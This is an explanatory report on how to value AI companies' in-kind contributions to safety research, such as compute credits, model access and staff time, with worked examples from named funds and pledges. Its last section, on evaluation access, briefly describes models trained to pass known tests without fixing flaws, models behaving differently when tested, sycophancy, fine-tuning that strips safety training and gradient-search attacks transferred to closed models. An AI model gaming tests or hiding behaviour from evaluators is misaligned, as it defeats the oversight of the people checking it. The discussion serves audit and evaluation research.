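# Measuring AI developers' in-kind contributions to shared safety work

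## What is an in-kind contribution to AI safety?

An in-kind contribution is something of value other than money, such as computing time, access to an AI model or staff time. AI companies make these contributions to external safety research, often alongside cash, and the organisers of joint projects tend to announce the cash and in-kind contributions as a single total.

The Alignment Project is one such pool. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, launched it in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. In February 2026, OpenAI added $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the fund then totalled more than £27 million, and grants were typically £50,000 to £1 million, with compute and expert support for some projects. Compute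 is the processing capacity needed to train, study or run AI models. Donors often give it as credits, which are prepaid allowances for using a provider's computing or models and cannot be exchanged for cash.

Published sources attribute only part of the £27 million to named contributors. The fund opened with over £15 million, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists up to £5 million of cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, without stating whether the £15 million includes them. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, introduced the credits with "in addition", which suggests that they are on top of the £15 million, though she may only have meant that researchers get credits as well as grants. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also gives compute. LatestLY quoted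 the company's post about "contributing compute resources", which gives no amount. When OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported £12 million in new money. Subtracting OpenAI's share leaves about £6.4 million with no published split. That remainder may include a contribution from Microsoft, but the amount is unknown.

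The AI Safety Fund is older, and simpler because it gives out cash. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, together with the philanthropists Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* gives only a joint figure of over $10 million. Neither the Forum's later grant announcements nor its annual report gives each company's share. The four companies may have paid nearly all of the money or a small part of it.

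The fund's payouts are better documented, though the reported totals differ. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* records $4 million for 12 recipients in a first round and over $5.2 million for 11 more in November 2025, about $9.2 million in total. In the same report, the Forum calls the fund a $12 million initiative, and its executive director writes that more than $10 million has been allocated. Administrative costs might explain some of the difference, but the Forum does not reconcile the figures. The Meridian Institute, which first ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. As of August 2026, the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed two rounds, with the remaining money set aside for "narrowly-scoped research projects".

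### Why a company might give little and claim much

Both pools exist to produce shared safety goods, which are resources or results that reduce AI risk and that others besides the giver can use. One example from the AI Safety Fund is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that SecureBio built to find out whether a model can give practical help with virus research. One developer's use of the test does not leave less of it for others. Companies that paid nothing towards it can also benefit, as can the public if it identifies a dangerous model in time. Economists call something with these two properties a public good.

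The fit is not perfect, because some people are excluded. The Forum makes the virology questions available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, but not to everyone. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which the Forum was withholding pending a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. But these restrictions are for security and don't depend on who pays, so the economic problem remains.

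That problem is free-riding. Suppose there are four rival developers, and every dollar spent on shared tests saves each of them 40 cents in accidents and lost trust, for a total return of $1.60 to the group. If all four pay in $10 million, each gets back $16 million and is $6 million better off. If one stays out, the fund shrinks to $30 million and each company gets back $12 million, but the one that paid nothing keeps all of it. The same is true for every company, so each does best by staying out while the others pay.

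Reputation can tempt a company to claim a lot for its gifts, because it earns goodwill from governments, customers and its own staff for the figure it announces, while the cost stays in its internal accounts. The most attractive gift is therefore one with a high announced value and a low cost to the giver. In-kind gifts fit this description well because the giver usually sets the price, and a dollar of credits may cost the provider less than a dollar. One gift can also count toward two promises. In 2023 the Forum presented the AI Safety Fund as "an important part of fulfilling" a pledge that its members had already made at the White House, to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. This isn't improper, but anyone who adds up the companies' promises will count the same money twice.

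None of this proves that a given company has free-ridden. Developers have their own reasons to want safety research done. OpenAI justified its grant by arguing that safe and beneficial AI "cannot be achieved by any single organization", which is a fair argument for a common fund but doesn't establish how much each member should contribute.

### Five kinds of contribution

The European Commission uses the term "in-kind contributions" for RAISE, a pledging scheme that supports AI in science generally. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* lists models, computing capacity, software licences, data and training among the things a company can pledge. For safety work, it is enough to sort contributions into money and four in-kind categories: compute, model access, information and tools, and staff time.

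Money is the easiest contribution to count, and the recipient can spend it on salaries, which credits cannot pay. But according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the administrators limited awards to research on models already deployed, so grantees got money but no early access to unreleased systems. The Alignment Project also lists venture capital among its forms of support, but this differs from a grant because an investor expects a return.

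Contributions of compute are hard to compare because providers report them in different units. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* gives the size of its free service for safety researchers as 80 A100 chips. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per grant in credits for Tinker, the company's own product. In October 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA pledged $250 million in computing for British AI safety research over five years, which EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* describes as capacity rather than grant payments. At the exchange rate in OpenAI's announcement, that is about seven times the total for The Alignment Project. It may not buy seven times as much research, because a large part of The Alignment Project's total is cash, while NVIDIA's figure is a valuation of machine time.

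Model access means permission and the technical means to examine a model. It counts as a separate contribution when outsiders get something that is not on sale: a model before its release, a version with the safeguards switched off, or the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Credits for a product that any customer can buy belong under compute. The depth of access varies widely. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that UK AISI had tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic under voluntary arrangements, without direct access to weights or training data. Access is deepest for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff.

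Information and tools can be very valuable even when they cost almost nothing to share. In March 2025 the Forum's member firms signed an agreement to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats against them, and dangerous capabilities. A single message warning of a new way around a model's safeguards may spare every other developer an incident. Neither the cost of sending the message nor any market price measures this benefit. Published tests and datasets are also contributions of this kind, whoever paid for them.

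Staff time is the least visible in-kind contribution. The Forum's working group on biological risks brought company experts and outsiders together in bi-monthly meetings, which fed into three published briefs, but the annual report does not include the hours they spent. It can also be unclear whose time it is. The Alignment Project's advisory board includes a research scientist at Google DeepMind, but Google is not among the named backers, and the government does not state whether she serves on the company's time or her own. Some expert help does not come from companies. Much of the support that the project's grantees receive comes from UK AISI's scientists, so British taxpayers pay for it.

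### From announcement to result

An observer can measure a contribution at four stages: when the giver announces it, when the recipient gets it, when the recipient uses it, and when the work produces a result that others can use. The amounts can differ widely. Suppose a company announces $1 million of credits for ten research groups. Eight groups complete the paperwork and receive $100,000 each, so the company has delivered $800,000. They spend $500,000 of it before the credits expire. Three of the groups, which used $200,000 between them, publish a test that other developers can run. Any of the four figures could truthfully describe the contribution, though the company will probably publicize the $1 million.

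| Stage | Amount (assumed) | Evidence an outsider would want |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | $1,000,000 | A public statement with an amount and a period |
| Delivered | $800,000 | Confirmation from the recipients |
| Used | $500,000 | Usage records from the provider |
| Turned into a shared result | $200,000 | A published test, dataset or paper that others can use |

The Alignment Project has made some progress along this path. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described £27 million as "available". The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's own website, later described over £27 million as "awarded" to more than 60 projects. That is an average of about £450,000 each, which is within the typical range, so the claim is plausible, although it is still unclear whether the total includes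 the credits. Awarded support has also not necessarily been delivered. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, grantees are normally paid monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and only exceptionally in advance. Each grantee also submits a final report, and the project team assesses whether the agreed outcomes were met. This is a decent safeguard against paying for nothing, but a report to a funder becomes a shared safety good only if other people get to see the findings.

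Plans can also change between the stages. In February both the government and UK AISI promised a second round of applications for the summer of 2026. By August the project's website listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, with other academic grants to follow at some point. Low demand is very unlikely to be the reason, since the first round drew over 800 applications for its 60 places. If the first round took the whole £27 million, as the website's wording implies, then no donor has fallen short of a promise. But anyone who had recorded the second round as a contribution in February would have to remove it.

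### What a company does for itself

A developer's spending on safety is different from its contribution to others. When OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant for outside researchers, it also wrote that it devotes much of its internal alignment effort to methods that can keep pace with more capable models. The grant is a contribution to shared work. The internal effort may be far larger and may do more good, but as long as OpenAI keeps the results to itself, that effort is part of the cost of making the product, as crash tests are for a carmaker. If the company publishes a method that its rivals can apply, the work becomes harder to classify.

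Membership fees are also hard to classify. The Frontier Model Forum is funded by fees from its member firms, and it reported operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Some of that money paid for technical reports that anyone can read, and some paid for running an association whose members include the largest AI companies, so a fair count would have to separate the two amounts.

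### Reading a headline figure

Most disputes about a published total can be settled by asking what was counted, at what price, and as a share of what. Published totals can omit much of this information, as an example from outside AI safety shows. In October 2026 the White House announced that eleven companies had pledged $2.4 billion in compute credits and science tools to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in scientific research. NVIDIA pledged $1 billion, OpenAI $200 million and Anthropic $150 million. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* pointed out that the White House did not explain over what period the credits would arrive, how the agencies would divide them, or how the dollar values were calculated.

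The first question covers the missing period and division, as well as the kind of contribution and its stage. A five-year pledge should not be listed in the same column as a one-year delivery. The second question is the missing valuation method. A giver can value computing credits at list price (the published price an ordinary customer would pay) or at the cost of supplying them, and this choice can change the total even when the amount of computing stays the same.

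Whether a contribution looks generous depends on the base, which is the total it is measured against. In 2023 Gizmodo compared the AI Safety Fund's $10 million with the $4 billion that Amazon had recently put into Anthropic and the billions that Microsoft had put into OpenAI. The $10 million was 0.25 percent of Amazon's investment alone. The comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because Amazon was not a founder of the fund and philanthropists paid part of the $10 million. The same sum would have looked much larger against what the fund's four founding companies then spent on outside safety research. A promise stated as a percentage, such as OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute, has no definite size until the company specifies the base.

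## What is a dollar of donated computing worth?

A dollar figure for donated computing is the amount of computing multiplied by a price. The company announcing the gift usually chooses both, often without publishing either, so two gifts with the same dollar figure can differ severalfold in what they cost the giver and how much they help the recipient.

### Chip-hours, operations and tokens

The simplest physical unit is the chip-hour, which is one AI chip available for one hour. The Center for AI Safety's free cluster of 80 A100 chips can supply about 700,000 chip-hours a year if it runs day and night. Providers can log chip-hours easily and recipients can check them, but an hour on one kind of chip isn't equivalent to an hour on another. NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, performs up to 312 trillion arithmetic operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. Its successor, the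 H100, performs about 989 trillion. For work that keeps the chip busy, one H100-hour provides as much computing as about 3.2 A100-hours, so about 221,000 H100-hours would match the cluster's yearly total. A donor who gives 1,000 hours on each chip could accurately report 2,000 chip-hours, but the H100s would supply about three-quarters of the computing.

Counting operations solves part of this problem. The count is the chip's top speed multiplied by the number of seconds and by the fraction of top speed that the work achieves. At a top speed of about 1,000 trillion operations a second and a fraction of 40 percent (an assumption), an H100-hour yields about 1.4 billion billion operations. But the top speed depends on the number format. NVIDIA also advertises the H100 at nearly 4,000 trillion operations a second, using shorter 8-bit numbers and a technique that skips zeros, so two donors could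 describe identical clusters with figures four times apart. An operation count also omits memory and the links between chips. A large model has to be spread over many chips that exchange data constantly, so a thousand chips scattered across ten sites may be useless for training it.

People who use a company's model over the internet pay by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes two operations for each weight the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations per token, and one that uses 10 billion needs a tenth of that. A gift of a million tokens is therefore hard to value unless the donor names the model. Many recent models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for those tokens too, so the same question can use very different amounts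 of credit on two models.

One good reason for donors to use dollars is that they avoid the mismatch between units. But the same computing can have several dollar values.

### Four values for the same computing

List prices are public, which makes them convenient for announcements, but they tend to overstate a donation's value because large customers negotiate discounts. Commercial deals have the same problem. OpenAI has offered startups credits in return for equity. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a startup gives OpenAI $1 million in equity for credits with a list price of $1 million, and that supplying the credits costs OpenAI 30 percent of that price. OpenAI has then bought $1 million in equity for $300,000. The startup may still be satisfied if it would have spent the $1 million on OpenAI's models anyway.

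Marginal cost is what the giver spends to supply one more unit, and it depends heavily on whether the giver already has the chips. This example assumes that an H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that the list price is $3 an hour. Running a chip that would otherwise sit idle then costs about 11 cents an hour, less than 4 percent of list. If the provider has to buy another chip for $30,000 and can use it constantly for four years, the purchase adds 86 cents an hour, bringing the total to about 32 percent of list, excluding buildings and staff. A company could defend either percentage as its marginal cost.

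Opportunity cost is what the giver forgoes by not using or selling the resource elsewhere. It is the best measure of sacrifice but the hardest to observe, because it depends on demand for the chips at the time. For a cloud provider, the alternative is usually renting the chips to a customer. A developer short of chips might instead have trained its own next model, and may value that use above the computing's list price.

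The value of donated computing to a recipient is the most they would have paid for it in cash. This is often below list price, because a research group with $100,000 in cash might rent cheaper chips elsewhere, use a smaller model, or hire someone. Credits also require work, such as moving code and data to an unfamiliar platform. But the value can exceed list price if the gift includes capacity that the group couldn't buy at any price that month. A funder could estimate the value by offering applicants a choice between credits and smaller sums of cash, and noting the smallest sum they accept.

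### A $10 million gift, worked through

All the numbers in this example are assumed. A company announces computing credits worth $10 million at list price. Recipients use 60 percent of the credits before they expire. Supplying the computing costs the company 30 percent of list price, and the recipients would have paid half of list price for it.

| Measure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Announced at list price | | $10 million |
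| Used at list price | 60% of $10 million | $6 million |
| Value to recipients | 50% of $6 million | $3 million |
| Supply cost | 30% of $6 million | $1.8 million |
| Opportunity cost, paying customers turned away | Sales lost | Close to $6 million |
| Opportunity cost, chips otherwise idle | Sales lost | Close to zero, leaving only the supply cost |

If the company had sold the computing, it would have taken in about $6 million and spent $1.8 million on supply. When it donates the computing, it still spends the $1.8 million but takes in nothing, so its opportunity cost is about $6 million. That figure would be lower if customers had bargained. With a 20 percent discount, for example, the lost sales come to $4.8 million. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, the company loses no sales and pays only for supply, which may cost well below 30 percent of the list price when no new chips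 are needed.

Unused credits normally cost the company nothing, because it can sell the capacity to someone else. But if it reserves enough chips to cover the full $10 million in credits and turns customers away, it can lose up to $10 million in sales while the recipients get $3 million of benefit.

A gift of computing credits makes the most economic sense when it costs the giver least. If customers are waiting to buy the computing, the company would do better to sell it for $6 million and donate, say, $4 million in cash. The recipients would be $1 million better off than with the credits, and the company would be $2 million better off before tax. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, the credits give recipients $3 million of benefit at a cost to the company of $1.8 million, which a cash gift couldn't do. Whether a company deserves full recognition for giving away surplus computing is a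 separate question.

### Falling prices

Suppose a research group receives $100,000 of credits when a million tokens cost $10, enough to buy 10 billion tokens. If the provider halves the price before the group starts work, the same credits buy 20 billion. The announced value is still $100,000, although the provider's own costs have probably fallen too. If a gift is promised in tokens or chip-hours instead, a fall in price reduces its dollar value but not its quantity.

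The speed of the decline depends on what is held constant. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50. That range is too wide for pricing a gift, and it reflects the falling price of matching older models' performance with new ones. A safety researcher who has to test the newest model pays that model's price and benefits little from the decline. Epoch estimates that chips improve much more slowly, with performance per dollar rising about 30 percent a year. This is the better starting point for valuing donated chip time, though it is based on purchase prices, and rental prices can move differently.

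The price of renting chips can also rise when they are scarce. *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* (The Straits Times, October 2026) described high demand and "lucrative prices" for computing at the largest cloud companies. The recipient of a long pledge of credits, fixed in dollars, gets less computing if the provider raises its prices and more if it cuts them.

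If the cost of supplying computing falls every year, a company spends less by delivering most of its pledge in the final year than at the start, yet it can report the same total. Recipients of the late delivery may get more computing, but only after several generations of models have been released and replaced. A schedule of deliveries by year would let outsiders tell early delivery from late.

### Expiry dates and rate limits

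Credits usually expire after a set period, and academic groups often start late because they first have to hire a student, get ethical approval or sign a contract. Providers also set rate limits, which cap the number of requests or tokens a customer can use per minute or per day. The two restrictions compound each other. For example, if a group receives $100,000 of credits that last 180 days, but can use at most $400 worth a day, it can use only $72,000 even if it runs at the limit from the first day. If its researcher arrives three months late, it can use at most $36,000.

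A donor can easily avoid wasting credits by starting the expiry period when the recipient first logs in, or by raising the usage limit for approved projects. Neither changes the announced figure. The share of credits used is therefore a fair test of the donor's programme design as well as the recipients' diligence. A low share could also mean that few recipients wanted the computing on offer.

### NVIDIA's $250 million for British safety research

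NVIDIA described its British pledge, announced on 14 October 2026, as a "five-year compute donation valued at $250 million", or $50 million a year. The computing is for research into the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Most of it is for the wider British research community, and an unspecified share will support three university efforts: the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by Oxford; the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by University College London; and safety engineering and robotics at Imperial College London.

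NVIDIA did not explain how it arrived at $250 million. It plans to fund the computing through its British "Cloud Partners", companies that rent out data centres built on its chips. It has yet to agree the choice of provider, the technical design and the commercial terms, so it set the total before it had settled a price. The $50 million a year may be a budget that NVIDIA will pay the partners, in which case it is a cash cost and the amount of computing depends on the price NVIDIA negotiates. Or it may be the list price of computing that the partners supply at a discount. NVIDIA's promise to "fund" access fits the first reading, while "valued at" fits the second. The partners buy NVIDIA's chips, so some of the money it pays them may return to it as sales.

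An outsider can still roughly estimate the quantity. At an assumed $3 per H100-hour, $50 million buys about 16.7 million hours a year, or some 1,900 chips running continuously. At $2 an hour, it buys about 2,850 chips. The $3 estimate is around 75 times the yearly capacity of the Center for AI Safety's cluster, measured in peak operations. It is also about a third of the chip count of Isambard-AI, the University of Bristol supercomputer that NVIDIA cites as an earlier collaboration, which has 5,448 chips of a similar generation. Even if the true price is well above $3, the gift is large for such a small field.

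The amount of computing the pledge buys should also grow each year. If a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year, $50 million in the fifth year buys nearly three times as much as in the first, and the whole pledge buys about 80 percent more than it would at first-year prices. But the terms are still to be agreed, and if NVIDIA's partners sign a five-year contract at a fixed price for a fixed set of chips, the researchers won't get that gain.

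It is also unclear how much of the work will count as safety research. NVIDIA says the computing "will be dedicated to agentic safety and security research". Yet it describes SOFAIR's purpose as exploring new open-source AI architectures and more accessible ways to build and deploy AI, and BOLD's as helping AI systems learn, adapt and work alongside people. Both labs can do safety work within those programmes, and BOLD's director spoke of building in governance from the start. But NVIDIA has not published a rule for deciding which of their projects qualify.

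NVIDIA has so far only announced the pledge. Its legal notice lists the pledge's value, funding, timing, delivery and use among the "forward-looking statements" that are not guarantees, which is standard language for a listed company. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* rightly described the pledge as $250 million "worth of computing resources". Until recipients confirm that they have received something, a ledger should record $250 million over five years as announced, with nothing delivered.

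### The Genesis Mission's $2.4 billion

The Genesis Mission funds scientific research, not AI safety, but its accounting raises the same problems on a larger scale. The $2.4 billion total for pledges comes from a White House fact sheet of 8 October 2026, *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century*. According to The Vanguard USA, the fact sheet omits the delivery period and the valuation method but gives an amount for each company. NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic account for $1.35 billion of the total. The rest comes from the chip maker AMD ($500 million), Google ($150 million), AMP and Emerald AI ($100 million each), and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Armada, Crusoe and Micron ($50 million each).

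These amounts add up to exactly $2.4 billion, but they may not measure the same thing. *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*, from the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, reported that Anthropic's pledge runs for three years and consists of access to Claude and its coding tool Claude Code, credits for use by other software, training and technical help. That figure combines subscriptions, prepaid usage and staff time, which have different marginal costs. A subscription that a scientist barely uses costs Anthropic almost nothing to supply, while an hour with an engineer costs the same whether or not the scientist learns anything. The article also mentions an earlier Anthropic offer of 10,000 "free or discounted" subscriptions to academics, and for the discounted ones, only the discount is a gift.

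MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* described a new AWS programme, the Golden Age of Science Accelerator, that offers federal science agencies and their research partners "up to" $50 million in credits over three years. A Russian report, *AWS раздаст $100 млн долларов облачными кредитами* (2026), described two AWS schemes for 2026 to 2028, each worth up to $50 million. One is for defence, and the other, the Genesis Accelerator Initiative, is for the Department of Energy, its laboratories and their partners. The two science programmes have different names and eligible agencies, so AWS may be offering up to $50 million for science, or up to $100 million if they are separate. It's also uncertain which scheme the White House counted. The Russian report says both schemes' sums are ceilings and AWS does not promise credits to every eligible applicant,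 so if the White House counted either programme, it treated a maximum as a commitment.

AWS applies the Accelerator's credits to contracts that the recipients already hold, which could make the credits worth more than the assumed half of list price. If an agency would have paid AWS for the same computing anyway, a $1 million credit saves it $1 million in cash, and AWS loses $1 million in revenue. If the agency uses the credit for a project it would never have paid for, it gains less, and AWS may lose only the cost of supplying the computing. The published total doesn't separate the two cases.

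Without a stated period, a reader also can't convert the $2.4 billion to a yearly rate. If all eleven pledges ran for three years, like Anthropic's, they would average $800 million a year, and over five years they would average $480 million. The companies also haven't published a plan for protecting the capacity when customers are willing to pay for it. The Straits Times found it unclear how they would set computing aside for scientists when demand is so high. If they do set it aside, the opportunity cost is probably close to what customers would have paid. If they serve scientists only when chips are free, the gift costs them much less, but the scientists have to wait.

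The Genesis totals are also hard to add together. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in "reported commitments" from members of the mission's consortium. That total covered computing, credits, access to models, cloud infrastructure, scientific expertise, research partnerships and direct funding. The department did not publish a breakdown, so the cash share is unknown. Adding October's $2.4 billion would give at least $3.2 billion. But MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reported that the mission's director, Darío Gil, put partners' computing and technology contributions at $2.5 billion at a conference in November. October's total may have included many of July's pledges, or Gil may have left out cash and expertise, or counted only support tied to the 297 projects he was describing. Until the department reconciles the figures, $2.5 billion is the safer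 one to cite, because adding the two earlier totals risks counting some pledges twice.

News reports also tend to describe credits as cash as the story spreads. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* named the credits in its headline, but its first sentence described the companies as putting in "more money", and it later called OpenAI's pledge an "investment". MeriTalk reported that the whole package of science initiatives represented more than $6 billion in investments from government, industry, academia and philanthropy. The companies' credits and tools make up as much as 40 percent of that.

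### What American non-profits must record

The recipient of a gift also has to value it, and in the United States the rules for doing so are stricter than those for a press release. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets accounting standards for American companies and non-profits, requires a non-profit that recognises a gift in kind to record it at fair value. Fair value is the price the asset would sell for in an orderly sale between willing market participants on the valuation date. It does not depend on the giver's cost or on what the particular recipient would have paid.

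The fair value of credits will generally differ from both the provider's supply cost and the value to the recipient. If a non-profit receives credits with a list price of $100,000, comparable customers usually get 20 percent off, and the non-profit would have paid at most $50,000 for them, a reasonable fair value is about $80,000, even if the provider spent $30,000 supplying them. The accountant still has to exercise judgement, because credits that the holder cannot resell have no market of their own. The estimate has to come from the price of similar computing, adjusted for any expiry date or restriction that would affect what a buyer would pay.

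FASB tightened the disclosures in September 2020 with Accounting Standards Update 2020-07, which applies to financial years beginning after 15 June 2021. It left the fair-value rule alone. Non-profits must now show gifts of goods, services and other non-financial assets on a separate line from gifts of cash and other financial assets, and break them down by category. For each category, they must also disclose:

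- whether they used the gifts or sold them for cash, and in which programmes they used them;
- their policy, if they have one, on selling gifts rather than using them;
- any restrictions that the donor imposed;
- the methods and inputs behind the fair value;
- the market whose prices they used, if the donor's restrictions bar them from selling or using the gift in that market.

Medicines best illustrate the last of these. A charity might receive drugs that the donor allows it to distribute only abroad, then value them at much higher American prices. A reader of its accounts could now see that it had done so. Computing credits raise a similar doubt when the recipient may use them only for approved safety projects but values them at the price commercial customers pay for unrestricted use.

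ASU 2020-07 applies to recipients, so donors don't have to follow it when they announce gifts. If they did, they would have to separate credits from cash and explain their prices, which would remove most of the uncertainty over the Genesis and NVIDIA totals. The rules also don't cover the federal agencies in the Genesis Mission, which follow standards from a different board, or the three universities that NVIDIA named, which report under British rules. They do cover American non-profits that publish accounts under FASB's standards, including any safety research groups among them. Their accounts could help an outsider check whether a donor had delivered what it announced, though a small gift may not be visible within a broad category.

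The rules for donated staff time are narrower. A non-profit generally records donated services only if they create or improve a non-financial asset, or if they need specialised skills, come from people with those skills, and would otherwise have to be bought. A month of an engineer's work on a charity's testing software would probably qualify, but a company scientist's time at a few advisory meetings might not, however useful the advice. Early access to an unreleased model is even harder to value, because no customer can buy it and there may be no similar product to base an estimate on.

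## How can access to an AI model be measured?

Evaluation access lets outsiders test a company's models, safeguards or practices. It has no market price because developers don't normally sell the most important parts of it. By contrast, outsiders can roughly value a gift of computing, even a badly documented one, from the rental price of an hour on an AI chip.

The developer's cost of providing access is a poor substitute for a price. Giving the first outside group secure access to a model's internals might take months of engineering, while the next group can use the same set-up at little extra cost. The developer's largest burden may be the risk of theft, even if no theft occurs. The value to evaluators is just as hard to measure because it depends on what they want to know. Access that is enough to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon may be useless for finding out whether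 it behaves differently during tests.

At best, one can describe access on several scales: how deep it is, how long before release it starts, how long it lasts, how heavily the evaluators can use the model, who they are, who chose them, and what they may publish.

### The black-box argument

Most later work on depth of access starts from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). As far as the public knew at the time, developers that invited outside auditors gave them little more than black-box access, which lets auditors send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access gives them full access to the model's internals, and grey-box access gives them partial access. The paper also introduced outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the company built and deployed the model.

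There are several arguments against relying on black-box tests. A model can receive so many different inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, so they tend to miss failures with unusual triggers. They can't easily tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Testers also can't prove that a model has no failures, however many queries they run.

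White-box access lets an auditor replace some guessing with calculation. The auditor can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would make a harmful answer more or less likely, and use them to search for inputs that make the model give harmful answers. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks do this indirectly. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a gradient search on an open model and trying the results on the closed ones. This also slightly supports the case for black-box access, since it shows that a tester who can only query a model can still get some of the benefit of white-box methods.

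*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box tests as the necessary minimum for an audit, because they show how the system would actually behave, work on any design and carry less risk for the developer. The evidence for deeper, white-box testing so far comes from open models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed current practice in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and found that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box testing on a closed model.

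### What each level of depth adds

| Access | Question it lets an evaluator answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What does the model do when a user asks? |
| Output probabilities | How likely is an answer that did not come up in testing? |
| Fine-tuning | Can a little more training bring back an ability that the model appears to lack? |
| Versions with safeguards removed | How capable is the model when it doesn't refuse, and which safeguard was stopping it? |
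| Activations | Does the model's internal state match what it tells the user? |
| Weights and gradients | What is the worst failure that a systematic search can find? |
| Training data | Where did a behaviour come from, and had the model already seen the test? |
| Staff and internal systems | Does the company follow its own safety practices? |

Output probabilities are the chances the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose it gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer without waiting for it to appear, but only if they thought of it in advance.

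Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. Developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but this may hide an ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An evaluator who can repeat the experiment learns what someone who stole the model, or a customer allowed to fine-tune it, could do with it.

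A version of the model without safeguards gives a clearer measure of ability, because evaluators don't have to get past the safeguards first. This is usually a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. If evaluators can also switch the filters on and off, they can find out which layer of protection is blocking harmful outputs.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input. Casper and colleagues illustrate their use with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with query access can only collect conversations and look for answers that seem to flatter the user's politics. An auditor with access to activations can train a simple classifier on them to guess whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, that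 is stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

Access to the weights permits gradient searches and direct changes to the model's internal state, but evaluators don't need their own copy. A developer can run the evaluators' code on its own servers and return the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In their comparison, it permits every test of the model that full white-box access does and rules out only copying the weights. A developer that runs whatever the evaluators send therefore withholds very little of value to an evaluation. Building an interface that is both flexible and secure enough to do this is still a research problem.

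Training data can help an auditor find out whether a model scored well because it had memorised the test, trace a bias to its source, or look for signs that someone planted harmful material. Companies can share anything from a list of excluded topics to a detailed breakdown that evaluators can search. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no leading developer that appeared to have gone beyond the most basic level.

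Evaluators with access to staff and internal systems can learn things about a company that they can't learn by testing its model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can interview staff, read incident reports and test the company's live systems. For example, evaluators might check whether the software that monitors the company's own AI agents catches harmful behaviour, and whether anybody acts on the alerts.

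The table's order is only approximate. A company can share its documents with an evaluator without revealing anything about the model's internals, or reveal the internals without sharing documents. An evaluator with the weights but no documents may spend weeks working out settings that the developer could have supplied in an afternoon.

### Time, volume, people and publication

Access that begins well before release gives the developer time to act on the evaluators' findings. But if it begins too early, the evaluators may test a version that differs substantially from the final one. Release is also becoming a less useful reference point, because companies use their most capable models internally first. For embedded assessments, Charnock, Williams and colleagues consider visits at regular intervals, after an incident, or unannounced at a time the evaluator chooses.

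The length of access limits which tests evaluators can run. With one to three weeks, they can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they have little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

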